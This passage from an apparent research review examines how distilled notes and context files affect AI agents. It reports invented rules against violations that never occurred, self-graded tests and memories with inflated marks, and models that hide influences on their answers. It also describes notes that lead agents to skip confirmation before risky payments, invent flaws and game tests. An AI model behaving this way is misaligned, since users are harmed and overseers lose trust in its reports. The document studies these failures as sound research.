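Nakayashiki also tested the opposite kind of luck, in which the agent chose the worse tool and happened to succeed. Lessons from these runs had almost no effect. Readers chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. The difference-in-differences was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5.

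One likely reason is that the log contains evidence against the worse tool, regardless of the lesson's content. ReasoningBank's instruction for failures may also contribute, because it tells the model to work out why the attempt failed and write strategies to prevent that failure, which assumes the agent did something wrong. However, the comparison is flawed because the agent in the scripted record gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one.

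There is separate evidence that such an assumption can make models invent problems. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues asked models to improve the rules around a game-playing agent and told them that its games were failing, although every move was legal. In 15 of 60 runs where the games happened to include a repeated square, the models added a rule against a violation that had never occurred. They did so in none of the 60 runs without such a pattern. The models also stopped inventing rules when the claim about failing games was removed from the instruction. One of the five models produced 11 of the 15 cases, so some models are more prone to this than others.

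Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instruction. The first added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and it lowered the rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instruction for successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. It lowered the rate to 3.1%, but because it changed two things at once, their effects can't be separated. Neither revision worked for every model. Mistral Large 4's rate rose from 16.9% to 18.4% with the added sentences and fell only to 15.2% with the single instruction.

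The writing prompt in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) includes a similar precaution, an instruction not to claim that one episode proves a lesson will work in future. Such instructions may also suppress useful lessons. All the failures in Nakayashiki's worlds were harmless accidents, so a model that learned nothing from any failure would have scored perfectly. A fair test of the remedies needs worlds where a tool has really broken.

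The experiment also tests only one artificial choice, in which the reader picks between two tools with one lesson in memory and the complete record available. A real agent rarely has such a record, and its lessons accumulate over many tasks, so the effect outside the experiment could be larger or smaller. The study does not measure how often agents fail by chance.

### Switching groups of lessons on and off

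Pham and colleagues' method, Randomized Block Curation, measures the effect of lessons on success in ordinary benchmark tasks. A single lesson usually has too small an effect to measure this way, so the software sorts the playbook into eight blocks of lessons with similar meanings. Before each practice attempt, it tosses a fair coin for each block to decide whether to include it in the prompt. A block's effect is the agent's average success with the block minus its average without it.

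An example with two blocks shows why this works even when blocks interact. Suppose the agent would succeed at these rates:

| Blocks in the prompt | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| A only | 60 |
| B only | 40 |
| A and B | 46 |

Block A adds 10 points when B is absent and 6 when B is present, so its average effect is 8 points. The coins make all four combinations equally likely, so on average attempts with A succeed (60 + 46) / 2 = 53% of the time and attempts without A (50 + 40) / 2 = 45%. The difference is again 8 points.

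The general argument is the same. As before, V(T) is the average success when the set of blocks T is in the prompt. The average effect of block j is

θ(j) = average over T of [V(T with j) − V(T)]

where T runs over every combination of the other blocks. With eight blocks there are seven others and so 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Because the coins are independent, each of the 128 is equally likely whether or not block j is present. The average success with j is therefore the average of V(T with j) over the 128 combinations, and the average success without j is the average of V(T) over the same 128. Subtracting one from the other gives θ(j). Nothing in the argument requires the blocks to act separately.

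How precise is the estimate? Let σ² be the variance of the result of a single attempt. Out of n attempts, about n/2 include the block and n/2 do not. The average of each group has variance σ² / (n/2) = 2σ²/n, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two:

variance = 4σ²/n

For a pass/fail result, σ² is at most 0.25, reached when the agent succeeds half the time. With 400 attempts, the variance of the estimated effect is 4 × 0.25 / 400 = 0.0025, so the standard error is 0.05, or five percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction, which is narrow enough to detect a very harmful block but too wide to detect a lesson that raises the success rate by two points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 10,000 attempts.

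Pham and colleagues used 600 to 684 practice attempts per playbook and compared attempts within the same task to reduce noise from differences in task difficulty. Each attempt provides information about all eight blocks. Testing the full playbook and then removing one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many attempts to reach the same precision, because it needs nine groups of attempts and each comparison uses only two of them.

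### What the blocks revealed

Pham and colleagues used ACE to build 33 playbooks, three for each of 11 combinations of model, benchmark and type of feedback. With the worst playbook, the model scored 8.7 on AppWorld, compared with 78.4 without a playbook, a drop of 69.6 points before rounding. It scored 17.7 and 31.2 with the other two playbooks from that combination, so the drop was not due to one unlucky run.

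In that case, ACE's Reflector, the component that extracts lessons, received only a pass or fail result for each task. The same model produced the three playbooks described earlier, which scored from 30.0 to 82.5, when the Reflector also received the result of each unit test. The extra feedback raised the scores but did not make the procedure reliable.

According to the block estimates, much of the damage in the pass/fail setting came from a block of 14 lessons, which included the rule about always submitting a concrete answer. The estimated effect of this block was −31.8 points, far too large to be noise. The block also nearly doubled the rate of needless answers. Because the experiment measured the block as a whole, it cannot show how much of the harm came from any one rule. The Reflector did not write the rule about concrete answers when it could read unit-test results. In the pass/fail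 setting, it had apparently guessed at what the grading program would accept.

After estimating the effects, the software shortens each of three playbooks by keeping only the blocks that seem to help, up to 40% of the original length. It then tries the three shortened playbooks, the three full ones and no playbook on fresh practice attempts, and uses whichever scores best. The table shows average success over 19 settings, 11 with ACE and eight with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

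| What the agent reads | Average success |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the system's own judgement | 53.8 |
| The best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.4 |
| The choice made by Randomized Block Curation | 66.9 |

The method beat the whole playbook by 11.4 points, but most of that gain didn't come from measuring blocks. Growing three playbooks and testing each as a whole scored 66.4, only half a point below the method. Measuring blocks helped more when the agent kept adding lessons for up to ten passes through the training tasks. In nine such settings, the full method scored 3.1 points higher on average than choosing among whole playbooks.

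Even so, the blocks are good evidence that the content of the notes matters. With ACE, lessons selected at random averaged 50.9, and those with the best measured effects averaged 61.9 under the same length limit. Both selections came from the same playbooks, so the presence of a playbook cannot explain the 11-point difference.

### When agents judge their own lessons

Most memory systems skip such experiments and rely on the model's own judgement. The rule about concrete answers received its 123 helpful tags this way. Every AppWorld task ends with the call that the rule describes, so the rule was relevant to every attempt and kept receiving favourable tags. The Reflector had evidence that the agent followed the rule, but no matching attempts without it for comparison.

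Across 81 blocks, ACE's tags were also only weakly related to the measured effects. Their rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The tags did sometimes reflect harm, as when Qwen3.5-9B gave the lessons in its most harmful WebShop block 586 harmful tags and 133 helpful ones. But keeping only the lessons with the best tags still gave a score of 29.5 in that setting, compared with 43.8 without a playbook.

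Advice needs to be tested because reading it is an unreliable way to judge how well it will work. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), GPT-5.4 read pairs of skills and picked the one it expected to work better. When the real difference was at least five points, it chose correctly in only 15.8% of pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. In one pair, the better skill named specific failures and their remedies, while the worse one gave general advice about procedure.

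Letting agents write their own tests does not solve the problem either. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to play Atari games, along with tests for those programs. GPT-5.5's final programs for Pong scored −21, the worst possible result, but got a perfect mark on the tests the model had written. On Breakout, its programs averaged 7.4 points. The average rose to 15.2 when each revision was accepted or rejected based on a test the model could not see or edit. The study used programs rather than notes, but a model that grades its own advice has the same conflict of interest.

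A stronger model may not be a good enough judge, because it can make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their past answers and reuse them. The agents gave inflated grades to wrong answers, and more capable graders tended to overrate the same ones. On BIRD, a set of questions that the agent answers by querying a database, the agent scored 52.4% without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. Correcting the inflated grades, without giving the agent the right answers, raised the score to 56.9%.

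### Testing one lesson at a time

Researchers can measure the effect of a single lesson if each trial takes little enough compute. Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-9B customer-service conversations that stopped at a single decision, such as whether to change an order or ask the customer first. They switched 12 lessons on and off at random over 20,400 decisions. By the formula above, that many independent trials would give a standard error of at most 0.7 points.

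Two lessons passed the screen. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the lesson to change the address first, and by 2.7 points with the lesson to list only the first change. The screen rejected four lessons that encouraged the agent to ask or confirm again, because each made the agent worse in at least one type of situation, which an average over all situations could have hidden.

Mitra and Saluja did not retest the two successful lessons on new cases, so the measured gains may be too high. In a second experiment, on a benchmark of tool use, a lesson about checking the current directory raised the score by 4.9 points in the screen. On new tasks the change was −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.7 to +3.1. When a researcher tests many lessons and keeps the best, its measured effect is usually due partly to luck and is likely to shrink in a second test.

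A neutral note, containing only an instruction to handle requests with the available functions, scored 4.5 points above no note on the same new tasks. This is further but weak evidence of a presence effect. An audit found that on 146 of the 240 test items, a correct response could be marked wrong. Without those items, the gain was 3.4 points, and its interval included zero.

The effect of a lesson can also depend on the other text in the prompt and on where the lesson appears. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that one skill added 8.4 points on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, but only 1.8 after they removed another skill. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* reports that in 10% of cases, moving a memory to a different place in the prompt changed the verdict on whether it had helped, hurt or made no difference. It therefore makes sense to vary both the surrounding text and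 the lesson's position during the test.

### Choosing between the two designs

Nakayashiki's design is better for finding out what one lesson does to one decision. The correct choice is known, the readers have the same information, and the controls separate the lesson from the mere presence of a note. But a researcher has to know in advance which decision to examine, and most decisions may not be affected. *MemCredit* (2026) measured the value of memories at individual decisions by web agents, and 86.9% of the interventions made no measurable difference. The average effect was about six times as large after a failure as at other times, so decisions after a failure are good ones to test.

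Randomising which blocks appear in the prompt can reveal harm that nobody expected, and it measures that harm on complete tasks with other lessons present. It is less informative about the cause. Leaving out a block also shortens the prompt, so a block's measured effect includes any distraction from the extra text. Someone who only wants to choose a playbook needs this total effect. To isolate the effect of the content, a researcher could replace each missing block with irrelevant text of the same length.

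A lesson that has a large effect on a decision can still have a small effect on success. In the backup world, Ellery succeeds 31 percentage points more often than Aldous. If a lesson made an agent choose Aldous 11.2 percentage points more often, success would fall by only about 3.5 points. With σ² at its maximum of 0.25, making that loss twice the standard error would take more than 3,000 attempts, all following a chance failure.

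The two designs can also be used together. In a block experiment on AppWorld, 14 lessons cause harm, and agents that read them give needless answers. A researcher could then stop an agent just before it ends a task that expects no answer, and show each copy of it the suspect rule, a different rule from the same block, or irrelevant advice. Comparing how often the copies in each group submit an answer would show whether the suspect rule causes the needless answers. Neither experiment would show whether the agent had thought about the rule or merely obeyed it.

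## Do notes change the way a model works, or only its score?

Notes can change how a model works even when its score barely changes. The clearest evidence comes from coding agents with context files, and there is less evidence on how notes affect reasoning about single questions. These effects need to be measured, because a model asked about them can mention advice that made no difference and leave out advice that did.

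### Five measures of process

The table lists five ways to look for a change in the agent's method. The examples use the question about Grand Duke Kirill's wife, for which the notes include advice to look up exact names.

| Measure | What would count as evidence | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The advised action | The agent looks up exact names more often with the real notes than with a placebo | It may look them up on every question, needed or not |
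| Number and order of steps | It looks up the name before opening other pages | Finding and reading the notes takes steps too |
| Length of reasoning | The reasoning gets shorter or longer only with notes that fit the question | Any extra text in the prompt can change the length |
| Choice of strategy | It searches by family relationship instead of guessing between similar names | Someone has to sort the attempts into strategies, and may know which had notes |
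| Internal activations | Patterns linked to checking names grow stronger as the agent decides what to do | The patterns may respond only to the words of the note |

The most direct test is usually to count how often the agent takes the advised action. By this measure, for example, the AppWorld rule about concrete answers nearly doubled the rate of needless ones. Researchers should also run the same tasks without the advice, because notes often recommend what an agent would do anyway. They should choose the main measure before seeing the results, because a trajectory contains hundreds of things to count and some will differ between conditions by chance.

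### Context files: more work for about the same score

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on 138 tasks from the 12 repositories whose developers had provided context files. Each agent attempted each task once without a file, once with a file it had generated, and once with the developers' file. The table shows the average number of steps (single interactions, such as running a command) and the percentage of tasks solved.

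| Model | Steps: no file | Steps: generated file | Steps: developers' file | Solved: no file | Solved: generated file | Solved: developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 40.6 | 46.9 | 46.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.5 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

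All four agents took more steps with either kind of file (p < 0.0001 for both). Success rose for some agents and fell for others. Results were similar on 300 tasks from popular repositories, where generated files added about 2.5 steps and lowered success by 0.5 points.

The agents spent the extra steps running more tests and searching, reading and writing more files. They also followed advice about particular tools. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the context file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This difference may exaggerate the effect of the advice, since a file that mentions uv usually belongs to a project that uses it, and an agent could discover this from the project itself. Comparing the same tasks with and without a context file avoids this problem, and the agents still used more repository-specific tools when they had the file.

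A further experiment linked some of the extra work to advice about testing. When the team removed the testing section from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2, the cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on the 138 tasks (p = 0.023) and from $0.33 to $0.28 on the tasks from popular repositories (p = 0.0035). The success rate did not change significantly in either set. Removing a section also shortens the file, but the team found no clear relation between file length and cost per task, so the advice to test is the likelier cause.

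Context files didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps any agent took to reach the relevant code, even though many of them describe how the repository is organised. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that the developers had changed in their own solution. The number rose significantly for GPT-5.1 mini, which ran several commands to find the context file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the text was already in its prompt. Some of the added steps therefore came from finding and reading the file rather than following its advice.

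The models also used more reasoning tokens. GPT-5.2 used 14% more with generated files and 20% more with the developers' files, and GPT-5.1 mini used 10% and 2% more. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the added instructions made the tasks harder. Longer reasoning could also reflect more careful work, or just the larger number of test results to read.

One reason the extra work didn't raise the score may be that the files contained little the agents could not read elsewhere. When the team deleted the other documentation from the repositories, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents they tested.

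### A warning about slow tests

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) varied whether and how agents received guidance. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, drawn from three Python repositories. The agents worked with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a hint to consult wiki pages in the repository. They attempted each task three times per condition, for a total of 288 scored runs.

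| Agent | No file | Whole file in the prompt | Wiki pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, % passed | 53.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Codex, % passed | 58.8 | 56.9 | 52.9 |

These differences are small, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time.

The context file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it in the prompt and 1.67 times with the wiki. Its average time per attempt fell from 2,689 seconds without the file to 2,066 with it and 2,032 with the wiki. Claude Code changed its strategy, shifting towards testing only the relevant parts, which matches the file's specific warning about the full suite.

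The evidence for this pattern is still slight. The counts come from four tasks, and the number of full test runs fell on three of them (p = 0.25). Khatri also found the pattern while trying to explain the shorter running times, not through a planned test. Khatri describes the steady fall across the three conditions as a dose effect, but opshin's wiki contained the same text as its context file, so neither condition gave more advice than the other. Codex's running time did not change.

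Claude Code wrote fewer tokens to its cache, which stores processed text for reuse, with the wiki than with no file. This was the only efficiency result that stayed significant after Khatri corrected for multiple tests, but it is hard to interpret. Khatri attributes it to a short hint taking up less space than the whole file. That could explain a difference between the wiki and the whole file, but not between the wiki and no file.

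Khatri also examined attempts that had failed only a few tests, where one useful fact might have been enough to make them pass. In one, the agent's code had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it waited for a request to fail and then tried again. The context file could not easily have prevented this, because the agent had chosen the wrong design rather than overlooked a local rule. In a follow-up of 36 runs, covering two such tasks and both agents, supplying the file never turned a failing task into a passing one.

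Studies of context files disagree about whether they save or waste effort. Lulla and colleagues, as cited by Khatri, found that AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output, while Gloaguen and colleagues found the opposite. The content of the advice could explain some of the difference, since an instruction to run tests adds work and a warning about slow tests removes it. In Khatri's study, with guidance, Claude Code was faster on opshin but 82 seconds slower on a repository with a fast test suite. A change in the number of steps is therefore most informative when researchers can predict its direction from the advice.

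### The same skill in a different layout

The layout of guidance can also affect what an agent does with it. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite the skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks in two forms, one with all the instructions in a single file and the other with a short main file pointing to supporting files that the agent could open as needed. Automated checks and a review of doubtful cases aimed to ensure that both forms contained the same commands, limits and requirements. GPT-5.4 attempted each task five times with each form, for 410 attempts per form.

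| Measure | Single file | Main file with supporting files |
|---|---|---|
| Different skill files or scripts used per attempt | 1.18 | 3.85 |
| Share of all steps that involved the skill | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Share of those steps in the last third of the attempt | 8.5% | 15.5% |
| Uses per attempt that led to visible work | 1.33 | 3.92 |
| Attempts that passed | 42.0% | 46.1% |

Much of the large difference in the first row follows from the layout, because an agent has to open more files to read the same instructions when they are divided up. The count of uses that led to visible work has the same weakness, since more openings create more chances to count one. The share of consultations that led to visible use is more informative. A model acting as judge found visible use in 76.0% of the times an agent consulted part of a skill with the single file, and 84.6% with the divided version.

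The later use of the skill is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues found that agents with the divided skill returned to it while checking and repairing their work. But an agent that read a single file at the start still has the text in its prompt and can follow it later without reopening the file, so its trajectory would show no late use of the skill.

With the divided skills, the agent passed 17 more attempts, a gain of 4.1 percentage points with a margin of error of 6.0. It did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and the same on 44. On a task that involved reproducing the code for a research paper, the agent opened a reference file on that subject, used it to set up and run a test, and passed all five attempts, while it had passed none with the single file. On a task that involved finding a planet's orbital period, it read and applied the advice on cleaning the data and detecting periodic signals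 but did not get the number the test required.

### Short notes for mathematics problems

The most relevant study for single questions is *Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had the model R1-Llama-70B solve 1,000 competition problems from MATH, review its solutions, and write short notes called "behaviors", each with a name and an instruction. One instruction is to count possibilities digit by digit without overlap, to avoid missing cases or counting them twice.

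The team then gave R1-Llama-70B and Qwen3-32B the notes on the topic of each new problem. The models were similarly or more accurate with the notes than with only the problem and a plain instruction to reason, and their responses used up to 46% fewer tokens. Results were similar on the harder AIME problems, for which a search supplied 40 notes each. The token reduction does not count the tokens the notes add to the prompt, though models process prompt text faster than they write new text.

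Didolkar and colleagues did not test a placebo, so the shorter reasoning they found is not enough to show that the models recalled a method instead of working it out again. Irrelevant text can also shorten reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports this effect with some of the same materials, Qwen3-32B and 500 problems from MATH. The model's reasoning contained a brief remark that the text was unrelated, and there was no sign that the model had misunderstood the problem. Some of the reduction that Didolkar and colleagues found could therefore be a presence effect.

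*Beyond the Opening* (2026), a study of three small reasoning models, links responses that open with "Okay" or "Alright" to longer reasoning and those that open with "First" or "To" to shorter reasoning. A note could therefore change the length of a response by changing its opening, even if the model doesn't use the note's advice. A better test would compare notes on the right topic with notes on another topic, and check whether the model skips the derivation that a note makes unnecessary.

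Didolkar and colleagues also tested whether a model could use notes to improve its answers to the same AIME questions. Accuracy was up to 10% higher than when the model criticised and revised its first attempt. The notes made responses longer in this test, so notes do not consistently lengthen or shorten reasoning. The comparison favoured the notes, because the model drew them from 16 attempts at the question, whereas the baseline had only one attempt to revise.

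The printed solutions mention the notes by name, but a mention doesn't always show that the note influenced the solution. In a problem about two dice, the model first wrote that adding two cases would count their overlap twice. It then wrote that this sounded like the note on inclusion and exclusion, a standard way to correct for overlap. The note may have prompted the correction, or the model may have attached the note's name to a step it was already taking.

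### Can a model report what influenced it?

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models disclose an influence that researchers had planted. The researchers asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the expected item, here Albert Einstein, appeared in over 99% of answers. The researchers then inserted a hint to leave that item out into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. Some hints gave a plausible reason, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, and others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why the item was missing.

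| Model | Fall in expected item, extreme hint (points) | Fall, plausible hint (points) | Disclosed the extreme hint (%) | Disclosed the plausible hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 56.1 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.7 | 92.7 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 | 85.7 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

Extreme hints made the expected item appear 73 to 92 points less often, but the models rarely disclosed the hints. They usually gave another reason, such as wanting to represent different fields of science.

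The rates for plausible hints may understate how often the models disclosed the hints when their answers changed. The team appears to have asked the follow-up question after every answer with an inserted hint, including answers that still contained the item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its answers with plausible hints. If all of those count as failures to disclose, the disclosure rate among answers that did change could be as high as 63% (35.3 / 56.4). The same correction for extreme hints gives only about 7%, so the main finding still holds.

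These rates also don't apply directly to notes, which are part of the prompt. In a small comparison, Hao and colleagues moved a hint about Abraham Lincoln from the reasoning to the user's prompt. The model then openly attributed the omission to the user's request.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a misleading sentence, or cue, to multiple-choice medical questions. The cue either gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or asserted without evidence that the option was correct. The second column of figures in the table shows the percentage of responses that did not mention the cue, and the last column shows the percentage of those responses that chose the wrong option.

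| Model and cue | Chose the suggested option (%) | Did not mention the cue (%) | Silent responses that chose the option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, evidence | 63 | 10 | 9 |
| R1-14B, assertion | 73 | 73 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-120b, evidence | 43 | 54 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b, assertion | 62 | 93 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4, evidence | 21 | 52 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, assertion | 49 | 87 | 61 |

The first column covers all 8,627 questions, and the other two cover a subset of 1,153. In that subset, about 64% (0.73 × 0.88) of R1-14B's responses to a bare assertion chose the suggested option and did not mention the cue. A few of these would have been wrong without the cue, but not nearly enough to explain the figure, so the cue changed many answers without being mentioned.

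Models also often seem to have mentioned evidence that did not affect their answers. GPT-5.4 mentioned the fabricated evidence in 48% of its responses on the subset, but chose the option that the evidence supported on only 21% of all questions. The two sets of questions differ, but many responses probably discussed the evidence and rejected it. A model's reasoning trace reveals more than its final response, but this does not solve the problem. The traces of gpt-oss-120b mentioned the cue in 94% to 98% of cases, so a mention was little help in telling whether the model had followed the cue.

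Both mismatches are possible because a written explanation is an output of the model, not a record of its computation. Text in the prompt can affect every word the model produces, including its answer, even if the model never mentions that text. It can also make an option seem slightly better at many steps, none of which looks like a decision to follow the text. Conversely, a model can mention a note because it is relevant, then reject it or cite it in support of a choice it would have made anyway.

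Linzmayer and Elhadad used a method that measures influence without relying on what the model discloses:

1. Take a reasoning trace that led to the suggested answer without mentioning the cue.
2. Cut it off after a certain number of sentences.
3. Attach the remaining part to the same question without the cue.
4. Let the model finish 30 times, and count how often it gives the suggested answer.
5. Repeat with cuts at other points.

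The cue is no longer in the prompt, so it can only influence the answer through the reasoning already written. The suggested answer typically reached 50% probability about 35% of the way through the 20 traces with fabricated evidence, and about 72% of the way through the 20 with a bare assertion. The evidence seems to have shaped the reasoning early, while the assertion had its main effect near the conclusion. However, models often settle on an answer late even without a cue, and the study had no traces without cues for comparison.

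The same method could help test distilled notes. If a model uses a note in its reasoning, its partial reasoning should lead to the improved answer even without the note. If the improvement appears only when the partial reasoning includes the last few sentences, the note probably affected the choice of answer more than the reasoning before it.

### A reminder compared with a placeholder

Researchers can also look inside the model. The integrated gradients used on ExpeL's notes estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced the output, but they don't show what kind of processing a note causes. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study processing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, into features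 that often correspond to recognisable themes.

In one task, an employee notices a jump in emails between a boss and a co-worker, and the next day the boss denies the employee a promotion. The model rates how likely it is that the two events are connected from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain". With a reminder to consider other explanations, weigh the evidence and avoid overconfidence, the average rating across this and a similar scenario fell from 5.94 to 4.90 for Llama-8B, from 5.12 to 3.80 for Gemma-2-9B and from 4.14 to 3.44 for a small DeepSeek model.

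The placeholder was about as long as the reminder but only told the model to read carefully, follow the scale and justify its rating. The reminder made features linked to analysis and causal reasoning more active and features linked to details of the story less active. The placeholder did not produce the same shift, so prompt length and generic instructions cannot fully explain the reminder's effect.

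The placeholder does not rule out another explanation. The team added up activations over the prompt, including the reminder, and some of the "analytical" features respond to instructions about analysis. These features could have become more active because the model was reading such instructions, whether or not it followed them. Measuring activations only over the text the model writes afterwards would help to distinguish reading the instructions from following them.

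A second experiment gives better evidence that these features affect answers. Mai and colleagues removed the reminder and, while the model wrote its response, adjusted the ten features that the reminder had changed most. Llama-8B's rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48, compared with 5.31 when they adjusted ten randomly chosen features. The advantage over random features was smaller in a task where the model chose a teammate from one of two groups with equally good records. Without the reminder, the model chose the group with fewer recorded actions 17% of the time. Adjusting the selected features raised this to 35%, and adjusting random ones to 29%.

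The activation analysis covers only three open models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, and three judgement tasks. The researchers also wrote each reminder for the exact task they tested it on, whereas a distilled note contains a lesson from earlier tasks that has to be useful in a new one.

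## When do models apply a note where it does not fit?

A note can change an agent's behaviour in situations where it does not fit. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote notes after harmless, everyday requests. In later sessions, the notes led agents to skip safety checks, reject sound work and hide faults in code.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked for confirmation before deleting some benchmark results, and the user replied, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The model saved a note that the user does not want to be asked before it acts. In a new session, the user told it to apply the month-end payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model applied the settings without checking in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without memory.

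### Notes written too broadly and notes read too broadly

Liang and colleagues describe this kind of error by comparing three sets of situations, which they call scopes:

- sc(H) is the scope of the experience. It contains the situations in which the history H justifies the preference or procedure.
- sc(m) is the scope of the note. It contains the situations that the note m covers as worded.
- sc_π(m) is the scope of use. It contains the situations in which the agent, π, acts on the note.

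Write-time overgeneralization occurs when a note covers situations that the experience behind it does not (sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H)). Read-time overgeneralization occurs when the agent acts on the note in a situation that neither the experience nor the note's wording covers.

A minimal example separates the two. Suppose that acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, such as deleting the user's own scratch files, and harmful everywhere else. The agent could save either of two notes:

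m_full = (act, c₀)

m_gist = (act, any context)

An agent that follows the wording exactly does no harm with m_full. With m_gist, it does harm whenever the new task x comes from another context, so its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c₀). If 30% of later tasks come from other contexts, the rate is 30%. This error is due entirely to how the note was written, since the agent followed it correctly. But if an agent with m_full also acts without asking in other contexts, it has misread the note.

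A raw transcript records the history itself, so it has the same scope as the experience. Any unwarranted action it causes is therefore a read-time error, whereas one caused by a note can also come from an error made when the note was written.

### Permission to skip confirmation

The first experiment began with 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old TODO file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user pushed back with one of six phrasings, and the agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The agent then started a fresh session with the note, the transcript or no memory, and was given a simulated high-stakes task. A model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9.

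In 200 of the later tasks, half from coding and half from everyday life, the agent could find a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, no user was available, but the agent could have found a problem by running an optional check. Across the two sets, notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet 4.6, and to between 35% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.7. The system prompt already included an instruction to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

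The table shows the percentage of unsafe actions for five Claude models on the 200 tasks where the agent should have asked.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The notes all came from coding chores, yet they did about as much harm in everyday tasks as in coding.

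It is debatable how far these notes overstate the user's wishes, because "you don't need to keep asking me" could express a lasting preference. The tasks with an optional check are clearer evidence, because a user who dislikes interruptions has not asked the agent to skip checks that it can run alone. Notes still raised the rate of unsafe actions on these tasks to at least 66% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% for Opus 4.7. In another version, the user asked only that the agent prioritise speed "here". Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied this to the task at hand, and the notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to between 51% and 72%.

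### Requests for kindness or rigor

In the second experiment, some users described a painful event and asked for kindness. Others described harm caused by feedback that let errors through, and complained that they had been reassured instead of corrected. Each model wrote ten notes of each type. In new sessions, each model judged mathematical solutions, arguments and poems that the prompt presented as the user's own.

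| Notes and measure | Model | No memory (%) | With notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness: missed an error in the user's mathematics | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0 | 29.3 |
| Kindness: preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 55 |
| Rigor: found a flaw in the user's sound argument | Opus 4.7 | about 1 | 60 |
| Rigor: preferred the user's stronger poem | Opus 4.7 | 55 | 24 |

Across five Claude models, kindness notes significantly shifted responses in the user's favour in 14 of 20 comparisons. Rigor notes had a more consistent effect, perhaps because about 92% of them contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with 48% of kindness notes.

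The study has no placebo note, but the two types of note provide a similar control. The same procedure produced both types, but they pushed judgements in opposite directions, so the mere presence of a note cannot explain both results.

The rigor notes fit the definition of over-application less well than the permission notes do, because a student who asks for strict marking may well want it for the next argument too. The agent's mistake was to invent flaws, which even a strict marker should not do. In one case, Opus 4.7 criticized a move the user made as attacking a straw man, but without memory it had praised the same move as wisely rejecting a false choice.

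### Test repairs that became cheating

The third experiment used a procedure instead of a preference. In each of ten sessions, the agent found a failing software test. The program was correct and read-only, but the test still expected the program's old behaviour. The right repair was therefore to update the test. The agent kept a note across the sessions.

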